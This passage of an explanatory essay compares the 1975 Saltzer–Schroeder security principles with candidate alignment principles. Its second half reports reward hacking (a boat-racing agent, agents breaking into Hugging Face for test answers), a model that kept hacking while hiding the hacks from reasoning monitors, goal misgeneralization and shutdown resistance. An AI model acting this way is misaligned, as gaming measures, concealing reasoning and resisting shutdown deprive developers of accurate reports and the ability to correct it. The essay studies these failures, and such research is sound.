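Saltzer and Kaashoek dropped separation of privilege from their list. This is odd, because Smith found it in wide use three years later, and banks, software teams and login systems all depend on it. They kept economy of mechanism and complete mediation, which Smith thought practitioners had given up, so they evidently didn't choose principles by popularity.

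A principle can outlast the argument first given for it. In 1975 the argument for fail-safe defaults was that people notice a mistake that shuts them out. The 2009 list instead points out that most users never change the defaults. Both reasons are sound, but the second explains Mirai better, since most owners of those cameras had left the factory passwords alone.

### Two doubtful principles that became routine

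Saltzer and Schroeder described two further principles from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers.

*Work factor* means comparing the work needed to break a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. This work is easy to calculate for passwords. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible passwords of four letters. Someone typing guesses at a terminal would need a very long time to try them all, but a computer making a million guesses a second would finish in under half a second. Most attackers, however, searched for programming errors instead of guessing passwords, and nobody could reliably estimate how long that would take.

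Researchers now routinely report how much work an attack takes, such as the hours needed to steal a key from Google's cloud or to get root through the OpenSSH flaw. These figures cover only the work of carrying out a known attack. The work of finding one is still hard to estimate, and Smith notes that work factors for different kinds of weakness often can't be compared. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* suggest focusing on making errors hard to exploit, because many people can use an error within days of it becoming public.

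Wagner (2021), in *Security Principles*, moves the idea to the top of a list of principles as "Security is economics" and advises against buying a $10,000 firewall to protect $1,000 worth of secrets. Neumann is more cautious, because a cipher that would take centuries to break gives false comfort if an attacker can bypass it. Estimates of the effort an attack takes also go out of date. By 2026, AI tools were finding bugs in OpenSSH fast enough that its developers sped up their releases.

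*Compromise recording* means keeping reliable evidence of break-ins, even those that nothing prevents. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to use it will notice. They doubted that this would work on computers, where a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever intruder can erase the record.

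Smith now calls event logs an essential feature of every secure system, and he added "Trust, but verify", which includes monitoring, to the second edition of his textbook. Even when logs don't stop an intruder, they can help an administrator work out which other machines to check. The old objection still applies to a log that the intruder can alter, which is a reason to keep a copy on another machine. A log also helps little if nobody recognises the attack in it. Google's and Amazon's monitoring, for example, missed months of experiments on their own clouds.

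### Some mechanisms lasted too

Several mechanisms in the 1975 tutorial would be familiar to an engineer today. One is a bit in the processor that is on while the supervisor runs and off while a user's program runs. A program can change which memory is accessible only when the bit is on. Modern processors still separate the kernel from ordinary programs in much the same way.

Access control lists have also survived, as has Roger Needham's suggestion that systems store passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the system scrambles it too and compares the results, so a thief who copies the stored list doesn't get the passwords directly. The password flaw that affected OpenSSH in November 2026 was in a library that does this job.

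Even the more exotic parts of the tutorial have been revived. CHERI put bounds and tags back into hardware after the slides had described the tutorial's long section on descriptors as more or less outdated.

In these cases, the mechanisms have lasted only in outline. The access control lists in Windows differ from those in Multics, and programmers have replaced the scrambling functions as computers got faster. A mechanism can last as long as a principle if it is described loosely enough. This weakens the contrast between the two and suggests that the principles may have survived only because they are vague.

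### Are they too general to be wrong?

*Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* gives some support to that suspicion, because it includes readings of the principles so loose that they rule out nothing. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2024) asked ChatGPT for code to store a password securely. Its answers averaged 3 points out of 8 on an established scale, and 5 when the request included the scale's criteria. They then applied the 1975 principles to the exercise and credited ChatGPT with economy of mechanism because its interface is simple and easy to use. But that principle calls for protection code that reviewers can inspect completely, and a simple interface to an enormous language model is nearly the opposite. ChatGPT also described its code as providing complete mediation because everything went through one library, although this did not involve checking anyone's access.

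The principles rule out many designs when readers keep the reasons behind them in mind. Suppose a web server sends visitors any file except those in a folder called /staff/private. The server compares each requested address with that name, but /staff//private leads to the same folder, and so does /guests/../staff/private, where the two dots mean "go up one level". Whoever writes the rule has to think of every spelling, because a visitor can reach the folder with any one that the rule misses. The principle of fail-safe defaults rules out this design even before anyone finds such a spelling, because under it the server should list the files it may send and refuse the rest. According to the slides, two early web servers had flaws of this kind.

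An early network file system violated the principle of complete mediation. The server checked a computer's right to a folder only when the computer first connected, then gave it a number to use in later requests. Anyone who guessed or intercepted a number could read the files with no further check.

A principle that rules out a design can also be wrong about it. For half a century, Unix has checked permissions only when a program opens a file. The harm seems to have been modest, and less than one would expect from a strict reading of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access.

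Vaguer lists have also fared badly. Smith's *Security Design Principles* describes nine guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 1992, including awareness, ethics and democracy. The US standards agency NIST followed in 1995 with statements such as "Computer Security Should Be Cost-Effective", which few designers would dispute. An international project produced several versions of "generally accepted" principles from 1996 to 1999, and another group tried to revive it in 2003, but Smith reports that both efforts failed. If vagueness helped advice last, these lists should have done better than the one from 1975. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the international project apparently ran out of money and the 1975 list had catchier names.

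### Reasons that still hold

The principles probably outlasted most mechanisms because they rest on facts about people that have not changed. Users complain when a system wrongly shuts them out but keep quiet when it wrongly lets them in. Programmers make mistakes that normal use doesn't reveal. As a graduate student in the early 1960s, Saltzer looked for holes in the time-sharing system that preceded Multics and quickly found quite a few. Some were simple programming errors, but more arose because the programmers had not absorbed the goal of keeping users apart. Every new platform brings in programmers who have not absorbed that goal either.

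If this explanation is right, advice should weaken when the fact behind it changes. Least common mechanism mattered less once people could afford their own computers, and more when they began renting space on shared ones. In 2001 a team at NIST began a list of 33 more technical principles, one of which was to isolate systems open to the public from those critical to the organisation's mission. This assumed that the two were different systems. As Smith points out, a company that depends on internet sales has to ignore the advice, because its public system is the critical one.

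Some principles remain useful because the reasons for them still hold, yet designers neglect them. Nobody has found an easy way to inspect 40 million lines of code, for example, but customers keep paying for features.

It probably also helped that Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings rather than laws. If checking every access had been a law, the success of Unix would have seemed to refute it. A warning only requires designers to reconsider their choice, which sometimes turns out to be sound. Digital's hypervisor merged two of the VAX's rings, which did no harm because the operating system already let programs cross between them. The principles can also conflict, as Neumann stresses, so no design could obey them all as laws. But this flexibility makes bad exceptions easier to justify too. Chrome's designers reviewed a gap in their design, accepted it for compatibility,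 and then spent years closing it. Flexibility would not have made the principles useful if they had warned about the wrong things.

People who may never have read the tutorial keep learning the same lessons from attacks and accidents. According to the slides, basic ideas known in 1975 "keep getting independently 're-discovered'". For example, Microsoft turned on its firewall after Blaster, Britain banned shared factory passwords after Mirai, and Microsoft began helping security companies move their software out of the Windows kernel after the CrowdStrike outage.

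Incidents don't reliably lead people to rediscover the principles, though. The Air Force's break-ins at Multics did little to change what most vendors sold, and cloud customers still grant excess permissions years after the Capital One breach. Incidents seem to change practice most when one company or government can change a setting for everybody. People also keep relearning the same lesson only if the same causes keep producing incidents, so this explanation depends on the explanation about lasting facts.

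### Reviewing a design before its release

Security specialists diagnosed most of these problems only after an incident. In August 2021, a proposal by Apple gave them a chance to do so beforehand. iPhones would check photos being uploaded to Apple's iCloud storage service for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo, designed to survive small changes such as resizing, and compare it with a list of fingerprints from child-protection organisations. Apple would learn of matches only after an account had about thirty, and an employee would then review them.

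That October, fourteen computer scientists, Neumann among them, reviewed this and similar schemes, which they called client-side scanning. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, went through the 1975 principles and found scanning at odds with six:

- Economy of mechanism: the organisations that supply the list, and whoever supplies them, become part of what every phone's owner has to trust.
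- Separation of privilege: the software maker, the operator and the list's curators must all behave, and a failure by any one of them can defeat the protection.
- Least common mechanism: a single failure could affect every user.
- Least privilege: several outside parties can widen what the scanner looks for.
- Open design: the target images are illegal to publish, so outsiders can't establish what the scanner is really searching for.
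- Psychological acceptability: owners think of the phone as theirs alone, and it would be searching on behalf of the police.

Apple planned to apply separation of privilege by including a fingerprint only if organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it. Abelson and colleagues replied that Apple could drop this rule under government pressure, and that two governments could collude, asking what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. As with the two keys on one ring, the protection depends on whether the holders are independent.

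Other researchers had meanwhile extracted the fingerprint program from existing iPhones. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched chosen images, which could have flooded Apple's reviewers with false alarms. Finding that weakness did not require the 1975 principles. Abelson and colleagues write in the January 2024 journal version that Apple had "at least delayed and possibly canceled" the system, so their main predictions were never tested.

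The closest thing to a test is Green Dam, an older program that China required on all new PCs from 2009. Its promoters called it a pornography filter. According to Abelson and colleagues, it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities, and a bug let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The program searched for more than its stated purpose required, and one flaw exposed everyone who had it, much as the principles of least privilege and least common mechanism would lead one to expect.

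The principles did not settle the argument about Apple's scanner by themselves. Abelson and colleagues admit that the standard software for encrypting web traffic also strains the principles, because it is complex and built by competing organisations. They consider it acceptable because everyone involved is trying to protect the device's owner, whereas they see a scanner as working against the owner. That is a judgement about whose interests a phone should serve. They also stretch the meaning of psychological acceptability, which in 1975 meant that people could operate a protection correctly. Users would not have had to operate Apple's scanner.

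## Whether AI alignment has principles of the same kind

The 1975 principles limit what a program can access, whereas AI alignment aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust an enormous number of internal settings until its output scores well on some measure, and they can't fully predict what it will do afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model "misaligned" when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions.

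Alignment researchers have been testing their ideas on working systems for about ten years. The usual way of building a leading system has changed once in that time, so we can ask which advice from the earlier method still applies.

### From game scores to language models

In 2016, much of this research concerned reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions in a game or a simulated world, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase that number. A programmer usually wrote the rule that calculated the reward by hand.

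Language models start from text instead. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* describes two stages of training. The first uses a huge collection of web pages, computer code, images, audio and video. The second uses instructions paired with responses, along with data on people's preferences. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Google then trained one version with reinforcement learning on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Reinforcement learning is therefore still used, but as a late stage in training a system that has already learned a great deal.

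A lasting principle of alignment would have to pass three tests. It must not name a particular training method. The reason for it must still hold when the method changes. And someone must have stated it before the change, so that later failures in language models can confirm it as a prediction. Anderson's diagnoses of early break-ins could not pass the third test, because he made them after the break-ins happened.

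Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, put a list of predictions on record. They imagined a robot that cleans an office and described five ways it could go wrong:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns its reward for an office with no visible mess by covering the mess up.
- Limited supervision: nobody has time to check every decision, so it throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers.
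- Unsafe exploration: it tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- A change of setting: it takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The examples came from the methods of the day, but Amodei and colleagues expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

### Measures that become targets

Goodhart's law, a rule from economics, says that a measure stops being a good one once somebody turns it into a target. Amodei and colleagues explained it with the example of a cleaning robot. Normally, a robot that uses more bleach has probably cleaned more, but if its designer rewards it for using bleach, it can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain.

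That December, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case. Researchers had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% higher on average than human players.

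OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy, and said a very small amount might have stopped the agent going in circles. Developers of language models later adopted feedback on a large scale, but people's approval is also an imperfect measure of the intended goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns of the same problem in agents, where even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions on a long job before anyone detects it.

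*Why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models which cheat more on agent tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a software tool that doesn't exist. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because both habits could come from a developer's priorities. In a plainer case, OpenAI agents taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face's systems, which led them to the answers.

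Goodhart's law holds for a reason that does not depend on the method. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and the measure usually leaves out part of what they want. Training then favours anything that raises the measure, even if it harms the part left out. Amodei and colleagues also mention genetic algorithms, an older method that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. One was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Goodhart's law passes all three tests, because failures have occurred under three different methods and there was a clear warning in 2016.

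### Penalties that hide the behaviour

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor it for signs of cheating. An obvious next step is to penalise those signs during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google where this happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

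Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. Anyone counting only those words would have seen a large improvement. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it failed to mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

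In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is the same kind of evidence as the pairs of similar systems that best supported the 1975 principles, though it comes from one small run outside any product. Cheng also notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

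A model penalised for mentioning a shortcut can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Giving it up also loses the reward it earned, so training tends to produce models that keep using the shortcut without mentioning it. The same reasoning would apply to penalties on any visible sign of misbehaviour, whatever the training method.

The early evidence is thinner. Amodei and colleagues proposed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose an agent trying to cheat, and warned that a capable enough agent might avoid them while doing harm in less obvious ways. They argued this without running an experiment. The warning is also arguably a special case of Goodhart's law, where the measure is the absence of suspicious words. It still deserves separate treatment, because developers rely on this measure to catch other problems. Dragan and Popa cite the accident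 as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Competence without the intended goal

In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin.

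Langosco and colleagues used the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They thought this might be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because an incompetent agent does harm only by accident.

The agent earned ten points for getting the coin and none for anything else, so the reward was correct and Goodhart's law doesn't explain the result. But on every training level, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same place and the same score, so training could not distinguish them. In such a case, which goal the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

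In CoinRun, researchers could fix the problem by varying where the coin appeared during training. Placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in a level.

Language models have shown similar behaviour. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, an early language model, had to work out expressions and ask for any missing values. When nothing was missing, Gopher still asked a question, apparently because it had learned always to ask at least one.

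Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a more extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model to imitate two characters about equally often. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the A questions only. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions but fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

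Suppose the model acts as Alice with probability *w*₁ and as Bob with probability *w*₂, and that they earn average rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂ on the training tasks. The model's expected reward is *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂. Training raises this sum by shifting probability to the character with the larger *r*. The sum doesn't include either character's behaviour on other tasks, so training does nothing to correct that behaviour.

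This reason is as general as the one behind Goodhart's law, but the evidence from language models is weaker. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the two characters there and describe their set-up as artificial, so they showed that such a failure can happen but did not establish how often it does.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of material, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave across many unrelated subjects. CoinRun gave a reason to distrust behaviour outside the training tasks, but not to expect misbehaviour to spread that widely.

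### Resistance to being switched off

Suppose a robot gets one point for fetching coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 points. If it can disable the switch without a penalty, its expected score rises to one point. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death, and the same is true for almost any goal.

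Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* sums up the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Arbital is a website that hosts many of the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment. The page explains why simple fixes fail. If the designer rewards the robot for having an off switch, the robot gains by making sure nobody presses the switch. If it is rewarded for being switched off when people want that, it gains by influencing what they want. If it is rewarded for shutting down on command, it gains by first building a helper to fetch the coffee.

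Amodei and colleagues mentioned a more promising idea, in which the agent works with a human to achieve the human's goals. It helps if the agent is unsure what those goals are. Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that fetching the coffee is worth one point to its owner and a 20% chance that it does two points of harm. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, the average result is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which case it is and will switch the robot off in the bad one, the average is 0.8. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain, or if the owner often judges wrongly.

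*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes later tests of language models by Schlatter and colleagues. The models had to run a command to get each new question. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some situations.

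*Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets the evidence more cautiously. Most of the results for twelve of the models could count against widespread resistance, and the tests may reveal little about cases where a model receives a clear request and clear reasons for it. Resistance in a few situations also falls far short of resistance that leads to a catastrophe. The off-switch argument does not refer to any training method and is strongly reasoned, but it has the weakest record of prediction of the four.

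### Penalties for side effects

Some remedies from this period lasted less well than the warnings. If a robot might break a vase, its designer can penalize it for breaking vases, but an office contains many other things to break. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty for changing the robot's surroundings.

Amodei and colleagues pointed out difficulties with penalizing change from the start. An agent that loses points whenever the world differs from its starting state will try to prevent all change, including changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous for a robot carrying a heavy box. Change is also hard to define, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as constantly changing.

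Another proposal was to penalise an agent for how much influence it could have. One standard measure counts the distinct outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds very little influence, because the agent can only press it or not. The agent might also smash a vase now to reduce its penalty, since it would no longer have the option of smashing it later.

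These penalties were easiest to study in grid worlds, small simulations where a programmer can list everything that exists. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) included tests for side effects and reward gaming. As the researchers expected, standard agents maximised the visible reward well but failed these tests, because they had no mechanism for passing them. Later papers, including *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), tried to go further. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that complex environments contain too many kinds of things an agent could damage for anyone to program a penalty for every side effect. It described a method that treats the written reward as incomplete as more promising.

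The difficulty is worse for an agent that handles someone's email, because there is no short list of objects to protect and a single message can change a great deal or nothing. None of the ten principles for managing agents that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published after the Singapore meeting is an impact penalty. Designers still worry about side effects, but they now rely more on limiting an agent's access. They could have predicted from the principle of fail-safe defaults that a separate penalty for breaking each kind of object, such as a vase, would cause trouble, since such a scheme lists what is forbidden.

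### Written lists of advice

Alignment has several lists that resemble the one from 1975. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* names four principles:

- The non-adversarial principle: developers should never build a system that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.
- The minimality principle: the first AI with general human-level abilities should do its job with the least, and least dangerous, thinking.
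- The understandability principle: the more developers understand of what happens inside an AI, the safer they are.
- Separation from hyperexistential risk: the design should be very different from any that could produce an outcome worse than death.

On Arbital, something counts as a principle only if it has informed more than one specific design proposal and more than one person thinks it is a good idea. This rule keeps out one person's broad wishes, but a principle can meet it even if nobody has built any of the designs. Saltzer and Schroeder, by contrast, drew on systems that people used and attacked.

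Two of the four resemble principles in the 1975 list. *Minimality principle* gives "Principle of Least Everything" as another name, which recalls least privilege, although minimality limits what a system thinks about as well as what it can access. Understandability has the same purpose as economy of mechanism, since people can't inspect what they can't follow. *Understandability principle* concedes that, in its broadest sense, the principle may verge on "an applause light", a statement that everyone approves of and that rules nothing out. The vaguer security lists of the 1990s had the same weakness.

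Arbital's *AI safety mindset* uses the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, to make a better case for simplicity. Its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers.

The non-adversarial principle has no counterpart among the 1975 principles. Saltzer and Schroeder assumed that some users would be hostile and told designers how to guard against them. Under the non-adversarial principle, as described on Arbital, designers should build an AI that doesn't want to get past its safeguards, and treat the safeguards as a fallback, like the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Researchers who secure AI agents by treating the model as untrusted start from the opposite assumption. The two approaches are compatible, since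 Arbital also recommends building the safeguards.

*Safe Design Principles*, a section of Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, lists eight principles: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, antifragility (learning from failures), negative feedback mechanisms, transparency and defense in depth. Its examples are fuses, locked cockpits and lifejackets. In *Safety Engineering*, Hendrycks recommends books on engineering for safety and on accidents with high-risk technologies, so at least some of this advice probably came to AI from other fields. For the same reason, little of it is about alignment, which has to deal with systems that, unlike a circuit protected by a fuse, might try to get around their safeguards.

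Defense in depth, for example, requires layers that fail independently. Two researchers in Germany found, in a preprint covered by *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor like safety lack*, that AI companies' usual safety methods would tend to fail together in some foreseeable situations.

### Ten years and one change of method

The record behind the four candidates covers only about ten years and one change of method. The change was partial, because reinforcement learning remained as a stage of training, and the Alice and Bob experiment depended on it. A sceptic could reasonably say that the warnings have lasted only because reinforcement learning is still in use.

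The circuit that became a radio is a partial answer to this, and so is the origin of Goodhart's law in economics, where people game the measures. Saltzer and Schroeder had no longer a record to work from than alignment researchers have, since they published only ten years after work on Multics began. Readers in 1975 could not have known which principles would still be useful on a phone. But Saltzer and Schroeder had evidence from a system in daily use, whereas much of the evidence for goal misgeneralization comes from games and constructed demonstrations.

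Hindsight is another worry, since people remember the warnings that came true. The 2016 list helps because nobody can revise it now. Of its five problems, reward hacking, limited supervision and changes of setting have caused recognisable failures in language models. Side effects remain a concern, though the penalties proposed for them did not carry over to language models. The record on unsafe exploration, meaning harm done while a system is learning, is less clear.

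A more serious objection is that the candidate principles describe failures but not what to build. An engineer can apply fail-safe defaults by listing what is allowed and refusing the rest, but Goodhart's law offers no comparable method. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several measures, which may be harder to exploit than one, but warned that the same bad behaviour might exploit them all. Developers can also grade each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that this helps to expose errors, mainly in mathematics, but that nobody has shown it can detect an agent pursuing the wrong goal over a long task.

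Two of the candidates do better. Google's accident gives a usable rule that developers should not penalize the reasoning that monitors read. CoinRun suggests that they should vary the training until the intended goal and goals that resemble it earn different scores. That works only for differences that developers can anticipate and reproduce. In another of their experiments, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled tasks with years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Developers cannot collect real tasks from future years to train on.

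Arbital's non-adversarial principle sets a goal for shutdown but gives no method for achieving it. Arbital calls implementing the principle "a major open problem". Until someone solves it, developers have to rely on stopping a system from outside, and most of the advice on how to do that comes from computer security.
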